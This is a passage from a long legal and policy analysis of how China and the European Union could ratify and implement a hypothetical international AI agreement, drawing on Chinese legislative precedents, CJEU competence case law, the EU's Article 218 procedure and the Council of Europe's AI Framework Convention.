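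Two other clauses in the draft would be useful models for an AI statute. Article 56 would have made treaties prevail over the statute where the two differed, except where China had made a reservation. This would settle the question for one field, while Chinese law has no general rule on whether treaties prevail over statutes. The draft also required fishing vessels to follow the conservation measures of the international commission for Antarctic marine life, without copying those measures into the text. If the commission changed a measure, Chinese vessels would apparently have to follow the new version even if the law was not amended. An AI statute could refer to the annex in the same way under Duty D.

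Officials justified the law more as a way to gain influence than as a way to meet an unfulfilled treaty duty. A senior lawmaker told the Standing Committee that most of the 29 states with decision-making rights under the Antarctic Treaty already had national legislation, and that a Chinese law would help present China's own approach, according to China Daily's *China plans to play a bigger role in Antarctic governance* (2025). A researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences called the draft a shift "from capacity building to rule shaping". Nearly all of the delay came before the bill reached the Standing Committee in December 2025, and adoption then took less than eleven months.

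### Tobacco

China signed the World Health Organization's tobacco control convention in November 2003, the Standing Committee approved it in August 2005, and it entered into force for China in January 2006, according to Shenzhen's health commission. Article 8 requires parties to protect people from tobacco smoke in indoor workplaces, indoor public places and public transport. Guidelines under the convention recommend full protection within five years. China still has no comprehensive national smoke-free law more than twenty years after approving the convention.

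The Standing Committee banned cigarette vending machines throughout China in its decision approving the convention, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Decision of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress* (2005). A decision approving a treaty can therefore contain a domestic rule, although a ban on one type of machine is far simpler than an inspection system. National law also restricts tobacco advertising, and several agencies have limited smoking in various public places, according to Tobacco Control Laws. Together, these rules still do not provide the protection that Article 8 requires.

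The State Council's legal office published a draft national regulation in 2014. *Subnational smoke-free laws in China* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2019) attributes its failure to opposition from other parts of the government, above all the State Tobacco Monopoly Administration. That agency supervises the state tobacco company, but it also sat on the committee steering the convention's implementation. The industry ministry, to which the agency belongs, led the implementation until 2018.

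Cities filled part of the gap. *A comparative analysis of smoke-free regulations in 23 Chinese cities, 2015–2022* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that 23 cities had rules that fully met Article 8 on paper by the end of 2024. These cities have about 178 million people, or 12.64% of the population; the national target is 80% by 2030. Nanping's smoke-free clause has only 23 Chinese characters, while Xi'an's has 7,141. Lanzhou dropped off the list because it did not renew its rules after they expired in 2023.

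Strict rules do not guarantee compliance. In the China Daily column *Ban on smoking in public places an uphill task*, Chen Weihua (2026) described people smoking in a Shanghai barbershop and on hospital stairways, although the city has some of the country's strictest smoking rules.

The convention's wording made the delay easier. Article 8 allows "legislative, executive, administrative and/or other measures", so China can argue that local rules and partial national ones count towards its duty. An AI agreement that left the choice of measures equally open would make similar delays easier. Requiring a national rule by a fixed date would be safer, especially since a developer could escape a city's rules by renting computing power elsewhere.

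### Where China has moved faster

China can also legislate early. The State Council issued regulations on controlled chemicals in 1995, more than a year before China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. China issued the interim measures on generative AI within eight months of ChatGPT's release. The law against cross-border corruption, which the 2026 plan listed for a first reading, passed that November.

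Speed seems to depend mostly on whether the leadership wants a rule and whether a powerful agency stands to lose from it. The subject matters less, since the same legislature took 43 years to legislate on Antarctica and less than one on cross-border corruption. For AI, notification and incident reports would extend the CAC's existing work and give it more authority. Inspections are more like tobacco control, because the ministries that promote China's AI industry would help write the rules and security agencies would have their own reasons to object. A government that wants to know whether China will carry out an AI agreement should therefore ask early which ministry will lead.

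### Hong Kong and Macau

A treaty can bind China with respect to Hong Kong and Macau even though most mainland statutes do not apply there. Under each region's constitutional document, the Basic Law, a national statute applies locally only if it is listed in an annex reserved for defence, foreign affairs and other matters outside the region's autonomy. An AI statute adopted in Beijing would not apply to a data centre in Hong Kong unless it were listed there, and Hong Kong's common law courts would not enforce the treaty without local legislation.

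Macau, with its Portuguese legal tradition, gives treaties effect more directly. The Antarctic environmental protocol took effect there automatically on 20 December 1999, the day Macau returned to Chinese rule, according to a notice from the Macao Chief Executive's Office (2008). The office ordered publication of the text in July 2008, more than eight years later. Even in Macau, someone would have to decide which local authority receives notifications under an AI agreement and how large the fines are.

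Hong Kong and Macau can also move faster than the mainland. Macau revised its tobacco control law in 2012, 2018 and 2022, and tobacco use there fell from 16.9% in 2011 to 10.6% in 2022, according to *Media representation of tobacco control in China*. For an AI agreement, however, the danger is that the mainland rules take effect first and developers train models in Hong Kong in the meantime, so Beijing would need to ask both governments to prepare bills before China ratified.

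### State laboratories and the military

Civilian state laboratories are the easier case because the State Council can instruct the Chinese Academy of Sciences or a ministry's research institute to report large training runs without waiting for a new law. But such instructions are often unpublished, so other governments would have trouble checking whether the State Council had issued them. A regulation that covered both public and private developers would be more credible, provided it did not copy the 2023 measures' exemption for developers that do not offer a service to the public.

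The CAC does not command the armed forces, which answer to the Central Military Commission. The Legislation Law allows the premier and the commission's chairman to jointly sign national defence regulations. The commission can also make its own rules for the military or propose a bill to the legislature. Xi chairs the commission, so coordination should not be difficult if he supports the agreement.

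Secrecy law is harder to get around because it is a statute, which even a regulation signed by the commission could not override. To let inspectors see classified material, the Standing Committee would probably have to amend the secrecy law or write an exception into a new law.

China already accepts intrusive inspection in Antarctica, where the Antarctic Treaty allows observers from other countries to visit its stations at any time. But the treaty also bans military activity on the continent, so China has much less to protect there than in a military AI laboratory.

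## Deciding whether the EU or its member states may conclude an AI agreement

China would join an AI agreement as a single state, but in the European Union, governments must first settle whether the EU, its 27 member states, or both would join. Under the principle of conferral, the EU has only the powers that the member states have given it in the EU treaties, and the member states keep the rest.

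If an agreement falls within the EU's exclusive competence, the EU concludes it alone. If it lies entirely outside the EU's powers, only the member states can join. The agreement must be mixed, with both the EU and the member states as parties, when each holds some of the powers it requires. In the many fields where the EU and the member states share competence, governments can choose either a mixed agreement or one that the EU concludes alone.

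### When the EU may act and when only the EU may act

Two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's founding treaties, set the rules. Article 216(1) determines whether the EU may conclude an agreement at all. It may do so in four cases:

- The EU treaties provide for the agreement.
- The agreement is necessary to achieve one of the treaties' objectives within the EU's policies.
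- A binding EU act provides for the agreement.
- The agreement is likely to affect common rules or alter their scope.

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, held in Opinion 1/13 (2014) that when EU law gives the institutions internal powers to pursue an objective, the EU can also make the international commitments needed to achieve it. The EU therefore does not need a treaty article that mentions AI to conclude an AI agreement.

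Under Article 3(2), the EU's power to conclude an agreement is exclusive if an EU legislative act provides for the agreement, if the EU needs the agreement to exercise an internal power, or if the agreement "may affect common rules or alter their scope". Common rules are EU laws that apply across the member states. The last condition matters most for AI because these laws include the AI Act.

Trade policy is always an exclusive EU competence, but few AI duties would count as trade policy. Under the CJEU's *Opinion Marrakesh Treaty* (2017), also known as Opinion 3/15, a measure qualifies only if its essential purpose is to promote, facilitate or govern trade and it has direct and immediate effects on trade. A ban on exporting AI chips to countries outside the agreement might meet that test, but none of the example agreement's five duties would.

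### How the Court tests for an effect on common rules

The test comes from a dispute over who could conclude an international agreement on lorry drivers' hours and rest periods. In 1969 the EU's predecessor, the European Economic Community, adopted a regulation on the subject. A year later the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, decided that the six member states would themselves conclude a wider European agreement, known as ERTA. The European Commission, the executive body, sued the Council. The Court of Justice (1971) held that once the Community has adopted common rules, member states may no longer take on obligations towards other countries, individually or together, that affect those rules.

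The Commission nevertheless lost the case. Governments had drawn up an earlier version of ERTA in 1962, before the regulation existed, and the Court accepted that announcing a new division of powers so late might have caused the talks to fail.

The CJEU applied the principle more broadly in *European Commission v Council of European Union* (2014), case C-114/12. The Council and the national governments had decided to take part jointly in negotiations on a Council of Europe convention on broadcasters' rights. Exclusive EU competence would have prevented the member states from signing the convention and, as Woods and Peers (2014) point out, usually also removes their veto in the Council.

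The Court annulled the decision. It held that the treaty and the EU rules did not have to coincide fully, as long as the treaty fell within an area that EU rules already covered "to a large extent". It did not matter whether the two conflicted. But whoever claims exclusivity must prove it through a specific comparison of the agreement with EU law, so the judges examined the disputed elements one by one.

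Two of these elements are useful for considering an AI agreement. EU law did not protect "pre-broadcast signals", the programme signals sent to a broadcaster before it transmits them to the public. The Court still counted them in favour of exclusive EU competence, because one option under discussion would have extended the existing definition of a broadcast to include them. Governments also warned that the convention might require criminal penalties, which EU law did not. They had no evidence that negotiators planned this, and the Court disregarded the point.

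Opinion 1/13 concerned whether the EU alone could accept new countries into the 1980 Hague Convention on child abduction. Nineteen governments and the Council opposed exclusive EU competence, and only Italy joined the Commission and the European Parliament in supporting it. The opponents argued that the EU regulation covered cooperation among the member states' authorities, while the convention covered cooperation with other countries. The CJEU disagreed, reasoning that EU rules would work unevenly in a case involving two member states and a new country if only one of the two had accepted that country into the convention. Beaumont objected in *Opinion on Child Abduction Judicial Activism by the CJEU* that the Court offered "mere assertion" and no evidence of such an effect.

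Under the same opinion, if an agreement within the EU's competence is open only to states, the member states can join it on the EU's behalf. France and Germany would therefore not be free to act as they liked just because an AI treaty admitted only states.

Opinion 3/15 dealt with the Marrakesh Treaty on copyright exceptions for blind readers, the treaty that China took eight years to approve. EU law let each member state choose whether to have such an exception, and several governments argued that this left them the power to conclude the treaty. The CJEU held that only the EU could conclude it, because EU law tightly limited the exceptions that a state could adopt. The court also confirmed that any comparison of a treaty with EU rules must take account of how those rules are likely to develop.

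One exception remains when both the EU rules and the treaty set only minimum requirements. The EU's competence is then not exclusive, because a member state can go beyond either without interfering with the other. Verellen (2017), in *Opinion 3/15 on the Marrakesh Treaty*, reads the opinion as reaffirming this exception.

### Shared competence and the choice of a mixed agreement

Shared competence does not by itself require a mixed agreement. *‘Facultative’ and ‘Functional Mixity’* (Govaere, 2019) describes the usual distinction between compulsory mixity, where the member states keep exclusive power over part of an agreement, and "facultative", or optional, mixity, where the agreement falls within shared competence.

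The leading case on the optional kind concerns an international rail convention, which the EU had joined while declaring that it shared competence with the member states. In 2014 the Council divided up the voting rights for a meeting of the convention's organisation, and Germany sued, arguing mainly that the EU had no competence to do so. The Court dismissed the action in December 2017, as the CJEU's *Commission v Germany* (2019) records. The case note *Case C-600/14 Germany v Council (OTIF)* reads the judgment as allowing the EU to act alone where it shares competence over the whole agreement. Some commentators had thought that an opinion on a trade agreement earlier that year ruled this out. Verfassungsblog (2017) argued that they had misread it, partly because the Court used the word "shared" inconsistently.

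The decision is therefore political, and the Council makes it. Many governments refuse to let the EU act alone because, as the Leiden Law Blog explains, member states can no longer exercise a shared competence to the extent that the EU uses it. They then lose their right to negotiate, sign and conclude the agreement. A government with a major AI laboratory on its territory would probably want its own seat on the committee that revises the training threshold.

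### The Framework Convention

The EU has made this decision for one AI treaty, the Framework Convention, and chose to act alone. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) compares the treaty with the AI Act. Both cover public and private actors and have exclusions for national security, military activities and research. The treaty's duties, such as those on transparency and risk management, largely overlap with more detailed rules in the Act. The Commission concluded that the treaty might affect common rules, which made the EU's competence exclusive under Article 3(2).

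The Commission also had to choose a legal basis, the treaty article that gives the EU power over the subject. It chose Article 114, which covers harmonising national laws for the internal market. The AI Act is based on both Article 114 and Article 16, which covers data protection, but the Commission treated Article 114 as the Act's primary basis. The Council had used the same article when it approved signature in 2024.

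Timing helped the Commission's case. Negotiators worked on the convention from June 2022 to March 2024, before the EU adopted the AI Act. But the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, so when the Council approved signature on 28 August, the Commission could rely on rules already in force, which it could not have done a few months earlier.

Twenty-four member states voted in favour of signing the convention, three abstained and none voted against, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2024). But Portugal stated for the record that matters excluded from the AI Act remained a shared competence. It noted that the convention does not exclude national security completely, because security activities are still expected to respect international law and democratic institutions. Portugal's position has some merit, because two laws that both leave out a subject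 do not create common rules on it. Under the Court's test, however, the EU's competence can still be exclusive despite a small gap if EU rules cover most of the area.

France was more concerned about votes. It wanted the EU to have 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, the treaty's governing body, and said that if it didn't, the Commission must propose letting the member states join too. In its statement, the Commission promised only to consider "other appropriate courses of action".

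France's position largely prevailed. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which approved the agreement's conclusion, says that only the EU should become a party. If the EU cannot obtain 27 votes, however, the decision says the Commission should propose empowering the member states to join alongside it. This is compatible with the EU's exclusive competence, because the EU can authorise member states to act where they could not act on their own.

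No EU member state currently appears among the signatories in the Dutch Treaty Database. This makes it harder for the convention to enter into force, because three Council of Europe members must ratify it and the EU's own ratification does not count as one of the three. Unless the EU authorises its 27 countries to join, all three ratifications must come from the Council's other 19 members.

### Applying the test to the example agreement

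The 2026 decision does not settle whether the EU or its member states may conclude future AI treaties. The division of powers depends on each treaty's "specific features", and those of the example agreement are very different from those of the treaty that the decision concerned.

| Duty | Closest rule in the AI Act | Likely competence |
|---|---|---|
| A: notice before training | Developers notify the Commission of general-purpose models above a computing threshold | Probably exclusive for commercial models, doubtful for models used only in research |
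| B: incident reports within 72 hours | Developers of those models report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | Probably exclusive, except for military systems |
| C: international inspections | Regulators can demand information and access to models | Disputed for commercial sites, member states for military sites |
| D: revision of the annex | The Commission can change the Act's threshold | Mostly the same as for Duty A |
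| E: penalties | Fines | Probably exclusive for fines, doubtful for criminal penalties |

Duty A resembles the pre-broadcast signals. The AI Act mainly regulates systems that companies put on the market or into use, and training comes earlier. But a treaty that moved the notice forward to the planning stage would extend an existing EU rule, and the Court treated that kind of change as altering the scope of common rules. The argument is weaker for a model that a laboratory trains for research and never releases, because the AI Act excludes systems used only for research. Portugal's objection would have more force here than in 2024, because the Framework Convention, like the AI Act, largely excludes research.

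In the child abduction case, the Court rejected a distinction similar to one governments might draw here, that Duty B concerns reports between states while the AI Act concerns reports from developers to regulators. If the EU sent some reports and member states sent others, the other parties might also receive two accounts of the same incident within 72 hours.

The EU probably could not conclude the example agreement alone because Duty C, unlike the Framework Convention, would apply to military laboratories. National security remains each member state's sole responsibility, so the member states would have to join for that part, making mixity compulsory.

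Commercial data centres are harder to classify. In the broadcasting case the Court treated enforcement as part of the area that EU law already covered, which would favour the EU. A government could reply that letting foreign officials enter private premises is a separate subject that the AI Act does not regulate, and the Commission would have to prove otherwise.

Duty D is closely linked to common rules wherever the annex covers the same models as the AI Act. If the committee set a lower threshold than the Act's, a developer could owe notice under the treaty but not under EU law. Much of the answer for Duty E depends on the drafting. In the broadcasting case, the Court could ignore criminal penalties because nobody had shown that negotiators planned them, but it would be unable to ignore a treaty clause that expressly required prison sentences.

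Negotiators could remove the need for a mixed agreement by moving inspections of military and other national security sites into a separate protocol for states. The EU might then conclude the main agreement alone, although the Council could still insist on a mixed one if any remaining duties fell within shared competence.

### How changes to the AI Act could alter the answer

The EU can lose its exclusive competence under Article 3(2) by repealing the common rules on which it depends. If legislators repealed the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, Duties A, B and D would lose most of their overlap with EU law. The EU could probably still join the agreement under Article 216(1), but it would share competence with the member states, and the Council could choose a mixed agreement.

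Delay should matter much less, because a duty that legislators have adopted but postponed is still part of EU law, and the Court also considers how the rules are likely to develop. A government would have a better argument if the postponement had no end date, or if a proposal to repeal the duty were close to adoption.

The European Commission describes the AI Act as full harmonisation, which generally leaves member states no room for their own rules on the same matters. If legislators turned the Act's duties into minimum standards and the AI agreement also set only minimum standards, the exception that Verellen discusses could apply. Adding "at least" to the agreement without changing the Act would not be enough.

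The EU could also strengthen its claim by legislating further. An amendment requiring notice before any large training run, including one for research, would close most of the gap in Duty A. The ERTA case suggests that the EU should adopt such an amendment before negotiations are far advanced, because by that stage other countries will have settled whom they are dealing with.

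## Taking an AI agreement through the EU's Article 218 procedure

When the EU joins an agreement in its own name, it follows Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The European Commission usually negotiates, and the Council decides at each stage whether to continue. The European Parliament can reject most finished agreements but cannot rewrite them. The Framework Convention took almost three years and nine months to complete the procedure.

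| Step | Who decides | Majority | Framework Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation to negotiate | Commission | Majority of commissioners | 18 August 2022 |
| Authorisation to negotiate | Council | Qualified majority | 21 November 2022 |
| Authorisation to sign | Council | Qualified majority | 28 August 2024; the EU signed on 5 September |
| Consent | Parliament | Majority of votes cast | 11 March 2026 |
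| Conclusion | Council | Qualified majority | 21 April 2026; the EU ratified on 15 May |

A qualified majority normally means at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A large country that wants to block an agreement needs at least three allies. Abstaining has the same effect as voting against, because only votes in favour count towards the majority.

The Council must act unanimously if the agreement covers a field in which EU laws need unanimity, such as taxation. The same applies to association agreements, which create close ties with another country, and to the EU's accession to the European Convention on Human Rights. The example agreement would probably need only a qualified majority, unless it counted as foreign and security policy. But if negotiators chose to fund the inspectors with a common tax on computing power, a single government might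 be able to veto the whole agreement.

### Opening negotiations

Outside foreign and security policy, only the Commission can start the procedure, by recommending negotiations to the Council. It did so for the Framework Convention on 18 August 2022, according to the European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026). The Council authorised the negotiations three months later. By then the Council of Europe's committee had been working on the treaty for five months, so the Commission was late to start negotiating for the EU.

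The Council can give the negotiator written directives and appoint a special committee of national officials, which the negotiator must consult but need not obey. In a 2015 case about linking the EU's carbon market to Australia's, the Court of Justice held that the Council could not use such a committee to impose detailed negotiating positions on the Commission. Governments have more influence through their later votes. If the directives for the example agreement barred inspectors from military laboratories and the Commission returned with a text that let them in, the Council could refuse to sign.

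Parliament does not vote on the negotiating mandate, but Article 218(10) entitles it to be "immediately and fully informed" at every stage. In 2014 the Court enforced this right by annulling the Council's decision on an agreement with Mauritius about the transfer of suspected pirates, because the Council had taken more than three months to send Parliament the text. But it left the agreement's effects in place so that the transfers could continue. For an AI agreement, the information would be most useful early on, when members of Parliament could still warn the Commission about clauses they would later reject.

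### Signature

The negotiator proposes signature and the Council of the EU authorises it. The European Commission, as negotiator, made its proposal on 26 June 2024, about six weeks after the Council of Europe adopted its AI convention. The Council of the EU authorised signature two months later by written procedure, without a meeting, and the EU signed in Vilnius on 5 September. The United Kingdom, the United States, Israel and Norway were among the countries that signed the same day.

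The Council's decision made the signature subject to later conclusion, so the EU's only duty to the other signatories at that point was not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Parliament had not voted and did not need to, because its consent is required only for conclusion. The EU can therefore sign an agreement that Parliament later rejects.

### Parliament's consent

Article 218(6) requires Parliament's consent for five kinds of agreement:

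- association agreements
- accession to the European Convention on Human Rights
- agreements that set up a specific institutional framework for cooperation
- agreements with important budgetary implications for the EU
- agreements in fields where Parliament has an equal say in legislation or must consent to it.

For other agreements, apart from those that concern only foreign and security policy, the Council must ask for Parliament's opinion. It can set a deadline and act without the opinion if Parliament misses it. The Framework Convention needed Parliament's consent under the last of the categories that require it, because Parliament and the Council legislate together on the internal market. The example agreement would need consent for the same reason, and probably also because its committee and inspectors would form an institutional framework.

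Parliament votes yes or no on the whole text. It has no deadline unless it and the Council agree on one in an urgent case. The internal market and civil liberties committees handled the Framework Convention jointly and recommended consent on 27 January 2026 by 77 votes to 19, with 8 abstentions. The full Parliament gave its consent on 11 March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to Parliament's record of the procedure. The resolution gives consent in one sentence and attaches no conditions.

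The convention was easy to support because the committees' two rapporteurs could argue that EU law already went further. They pointed out that the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, while the convention has no explicit rule on it. A treaty that let foreign inspectors into European laboratories would be much harder to support, and the 2026 result is weak evidence of how a vote on it would go.

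### Conclusion, deposit and the twenty months

After Parliament consents, the Council votes again, this time on concluding the agreement. The Council's secretariat prepared the *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (Council of the European Union, 2026) on 8 April, and foreign ministers adopted it in Luxembourg on 21 April. The EU ratified on 15 May in Chișinău, Moldova, during a session of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers (Council of Europe, 2026).

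Just over twenty months, or 617 days, had passed since signature.

| Period | Days | What the EU was waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 to 3 June 2025 | 271 | The Commission's proposal to conclude |
| 3 June to 29 July 2025 | 56 | The Council's request for consent |
| 29 July 2025 to 11 March 2026 | 225 | Parliament's vote |
| 11 March to 21 April 2026 | 41 | The Council's decision |
| 21 April to 15 May 2026 | 24 | Ratification |

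The longest wait was for the European Commission to propose concluding the agreement. Its legal argument was nearly the same as the one it had made for signature a year earlier, so difficult new analysis can't explain the delay. A new Commission took office in December 2024, which may explain some of it. The Commission could have sent both proposals to the Council at once, as it often does for other agreements.

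The Council's request reached Parliament on 29 July, and the committees responsible appointed their rapporteurs on 12 September, after the summer break. They voted four and a half months later, even though they could not amend the text and three of the four committees that were asked for an opinion had declined to give one. The fourth, on culture, sent a supportive letter in December.

Nothing in these records suggests a serious political dispute. The EU was slow mainly because nobody was in a hurry, and moving faster would not have brought the treaty into force, since no other signatory had ratified it. The EU can move much more quickly. In June 2016 the Commission proposed ratifying the Paris climate agreement, and the EU ratified it in early October, the day after Parliament consented.

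### The declaration on private actors

The EU declared that it would apply the Framework Convention's principles and obligations to private companies rather than address the risks by other measures. The Council of the European Union approved this declaration together with the treaty. The declaration covers Chapters II to VI, which deal with human rights and democratic processes, general principles such as transparency, remedies for victims, risk management and implementation. Under the declaration, the EU will apply these chapters to companies through the AI Act, and other EU laws may contribute.

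The commitment is limited to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, a list that does not mention development or training. The declaration would probably not cover a company that trained a model in France but never released or used it, whereas Duty A of the example agreement would require that company to notify the government before training began. The declaration would probably also not cover companies that sell AI systems only outside the EU.

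Remedies may prove the weakest point. Article 14 of the Framework Convention requires "accessible and effective remedies" for human rights violations, at least where a party's other international obligations already call for them. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, has argued that the Act's fines can punish a company without compensating anyone it harmed. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it after national governments resisted. The Commission points instead to the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers part of the gap. Another party could reasonably ask whether that is enough.

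The declaration also ties an international commitment to a law that the EU can amend. If legislators repealed part of the AI Act, the EU would still have to apply the convention's Chapters II to VI to companies, and would need another law to do so. Alternatively, it could amend the declaration, which the convention allows at any time, and switch to "other appropriate measures". It could not use a reservation to avoid the obligation, because the convention permits only one, for federal states. Once the convention binds the EU, other parties will have regular chances to raise such questions, because each party must report on its measures within two years and periodically after that.

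### Positions in treaty bodies

Many agreements set up a body that keeps taking decisions after the treaty enters into force. Under Article 218(9), the Council decides what position the EU will take whenever such a body is about to adopt acts with legal effects. The Commission proposes the position and the Council normally approves it by qualified majority. Parliament has a right to be informed but no vote.

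In a 2014 case about an international wine organisation, the Court held that even non-binding recommendations can have "legal effects" if they decisively influence EU legislation. If the AI Act required companies to measure computing power by a treaty body's recommended method, the Council would probably have to approve the EU's position before that body changed the method.

For the Framework Convention, the first such decision will probably concern the rules of procedure of the Conference of the Parties. Those rules will determine whether the EU gets the 27 votes it wants. The Conference must adopt them by consensus, so a single other party could block them. The Council of the European Union also wants a say in every position the EU takes at the Conference, "whatever its nature", including on matters without legal effects. Each member state may send one representative with the Commission's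 delegation. The Council told the Commission not to discuss AI activities that protect national security.

Duty D of the example agreement would make Article 218(9) far more important. Suppose the committee planned to vote in sixty days on halving the training threshold. Before then, the Commission would have to assess the change and draft a proposal, national officials would have to agree on it, and ministers would have to vote. Sixty days might be enough if everyone had expected the change. If the Council failed to agree in time, the EU would have no position and its representative would probably have to abstain.

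Even a timely decision settles only how the EU votes. If the committee decided by majority, the other parties could outvote the EU and bind it to a threshold that the Council had opposed. Governments worried about this should use the negotiations to ask for a right to object to annex changes, since Article 218 would not give them one later.

Article 218(7) offers a faster way to approve later changes to an agreement. When the Council concludes an agreement that lets a treaty body adopt changes, it can authorise the negotiator to approve them on the EU's behalf, and can attach conditions. For example, it could let the Commission accept any new threshold no lower than the AI Act's, but require a Council decision for a lower, and therefore stricter, one. China's Standing Committee could give the State Council a similar authorisation.

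Neither route is available for every change. Article 218(9) excludes acts that supplement or amend the agreement's institutional framework, so the EU would need the full procedure if a committee tried to create a new inspectorate through the annex. An ordinary amendment would probably need it too. Parliament has good reason to read an annex clause closely before consenting, because it may never vote on the numbers. It could press the Commission to promise to consult it before each revision, and would have the most leverage just before the consent vote.

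### Rejection by Parliament

In July 2012 Parliament refused consent to the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), a treaty on enforcing intellectual property rights, by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. The EU and 22 of its member states had signed it that January. Large protests followed in several countries over fears that the treaty would lead to internet monitoring and censorship. Critics also objected to its vague wording and to years of closed-door negotiations.

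The Commission had asked the Court whether ACTA was compatible with EU law and wanted Parliament to wait for the answer, but Parliament rejected the treaty without waiting. The Council cannot override such a refusal, so the EU could not join ACTA, which has never entered into force.

An AI agreement could face the same objections. Governments tend to negotiate security matters in secret, and a phrase such as "serious incident" could alarm software developers as much as ACTA's clauses on internet providers alarmed its opponents. The Commission would do well to publish drafts and explain early which companies the duties would cover.

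A refusal can also lead to a better agreement. In February 2010 Parliament rejected a deal that gave the United States access to European bank transfer data for counter-terrorism investigations. The two sides renegotiated, and in July Parliament approved a version with more safeguards. This worked because only two parties had to reopen the text. If an AI treaty had thirty parties, the others might prefer to go ahead without the EU.

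### Referral to the Court

Under Article 218(11), Parliament, the Council, the Commission or any member state can ask the Court whether a planned agreement is compatible with the EU treaties. If the Court finds that it isn't, the agreement cannot enter into force for the EU unless the parties amend it or the member states revise the EU treaties. The request must come before the EU concludes the agreement. After that, a government that objects has to challenge the Council's decision instead.

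Parliament used this power in January 2026 against the EU's trade agreement with Mercosur, a South American trade bloc. It voted for a referral by 334 to 324, four days after the EU signed. Parliament asked, among other things, whether the Commission could split off the trade part so that national parliaments would not have to ratify it. When Parliament itself requests an opinion, its rules postpone the consent vote until the Court has answered. A narrow majority can therefore delay an agreement that it might not be able to defeat. The EU can still apply parts of the agreement provisionally in the meantime, and in February the Commission announced that it would do so with the trade part.

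The Court is slow by the standards of AI development. Belgium asked about the investment court in the EU's trade agreement with Canada in September 2017 and received a favourable opinion in April 2019. Parliament's request about an agreement to share airline passenger data with Canada took about two and a half years. In 2017 the Court ruled that the EU could not conclude that agreement as it stood, because parts of it violated the rights to privacy and data protection.

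The passenger data case is a warning for Duty B, because an incident report might include users' conversations with a chatbot. Sending these to dozens of governments would raise similar questions about who may read the data, for what purpose and for how long. Duty C could prompt a referral as well, either from a government that thought the EU had exceeded its powers or from members of Parliament concerned about searches of private premises. The Commission could reduce the risk by requesting an opinion itself as soon as the text was stable, while other countries were still approving it.

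### Parliament's call for a new agreement

On 12 November 2026 Parliament called for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with the EU in a leading role. It did so in a long resolution on AI and the EU's institutions, which also covered electoral law and a proposed AI "observatory" inside Parliament. Members adopted it by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). The newspaper says the agreement would cover technologies with "global security and societal implications", which is wider than AI, and mentions no specific duties, thresholds or inspection body.

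Parliament's constitutional affairs committee invited members of national parliaments to debate a possible international convention on AI in April, according to the European Parliament's *The Institutional aspects of AI* (2026), and backed the non-proliferation model in early October.

A plenary debate later that month showed that members had settled little else. Axel Voss, a German conservative, wanted international inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, along with mandatory testing before release, incident notification and liability rules. Sergey Lagodinsky, also from Germany, proposed a binding "AI restraint treaty" that would include the United States and China and build on the G7's Hiroshima process. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member who had voted for the Framework Convention in committee, said Europe must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape global rules,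 and accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet". The example agreement's inspections would probably divide Parliament along similar lines.

The resolution does not start the Article 218 procedure, because Parliament cannot authorise negotiations or instruct the Commission to recommend them. Jozef Síkela, who spoke for the Commission in the October debate, supported more international work on evaluating and verifying models, but Soares reports no promise of a negotiating mandate. Síkela pointed to existing forums such as the G7, the OECD and the network of AI safety institutes, most of whose work is non-binding.

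Even a non-binding arrangement would involve the Council. In 2016 the Court annulled the Commission's decision to sign a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland because the Council had not approved it first. Papers the Council circulated in March 2026 include a Commission request for permission to negotiate a non-binding joint statement with Japan under their digital partnership. Such texts do not need Parliament's consent.

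## Mixed agreements and the member states' national security powers

Because Duty C would open military laboratories to international inspectors, the example agreement would probably have to be mixed, with both the EU and its member states as parties. The EU would follow the Article 218 procedure, and each of the 27 member states would also have to approve and ratify the agreement under its own constitution.

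### Who approves in the member states

In Germany, Article 59(2) of the Basic Law, the constitution, requires a federal statute for any treaty that regulates the country's political relations or concerns matters of federal legislation. The Bundestag, the elected chamber, votes on the statute. The Bundesrat, which represents the governments of the 16 federal states, also takes part and can block the statute if federal laws on that subject need its consent. The Constitutional Court can still strike down the statute after it passes. In 2020 it struck down the statute approving a European patent court, and the Bundestag had to vote again. The statute had needed a two-thirds majority of all Bundestag members, but only about 35 members had been in the chamber for the vote.

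Article 53 of the French constitution requires an act of parliament for certain treaties, including those that commit state finances or change matters governed by statute. The example agreement would almost certainly need one because of its penalties and inspections. The National Assembly and the Senate both vote, and the President then ratifies. Before ratification, sixty members of either chamber can ask the Constitutional Council whether the treaty is compatible with the constitution. If it isn't, France must amend the constitution before it can ratify.

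Belgium's regions and language communities have treaty powers in their own fields. A treaty that concerns those fields needs the approval of their parliaments as well as the federal one, so ratification by all 27 EU member states can require many more than 27 parliamentary votes. An AI agreement could well concern those fields, since the regions run much of Belgium's economic and research policy.

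### The trade agreement with Canada

Wallonia, Belgium's French-speaking region, held up the signing of the EU's trade agreement with Canada (CETA) in October 2016 by refusing its consent. It was one of five regional governments in Belgium that had to approve the agreement, according to Policy Magazine's *Canada and the EU*. Wallonia agreed to the signing after winning some concessions, but it has not agreed to ratification.

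Canada and the EU have applied most of CETA provisionally since September 2017. HillNotes' *Ratifying the Canada–European Union Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement* (2025), from Canada's Library of Parliament, reports that about 90% of the agreement is in force, including nearly all the tariff cuts. The main part not yet in force is investor protection, including a new court to hear investors' disputes with governments.

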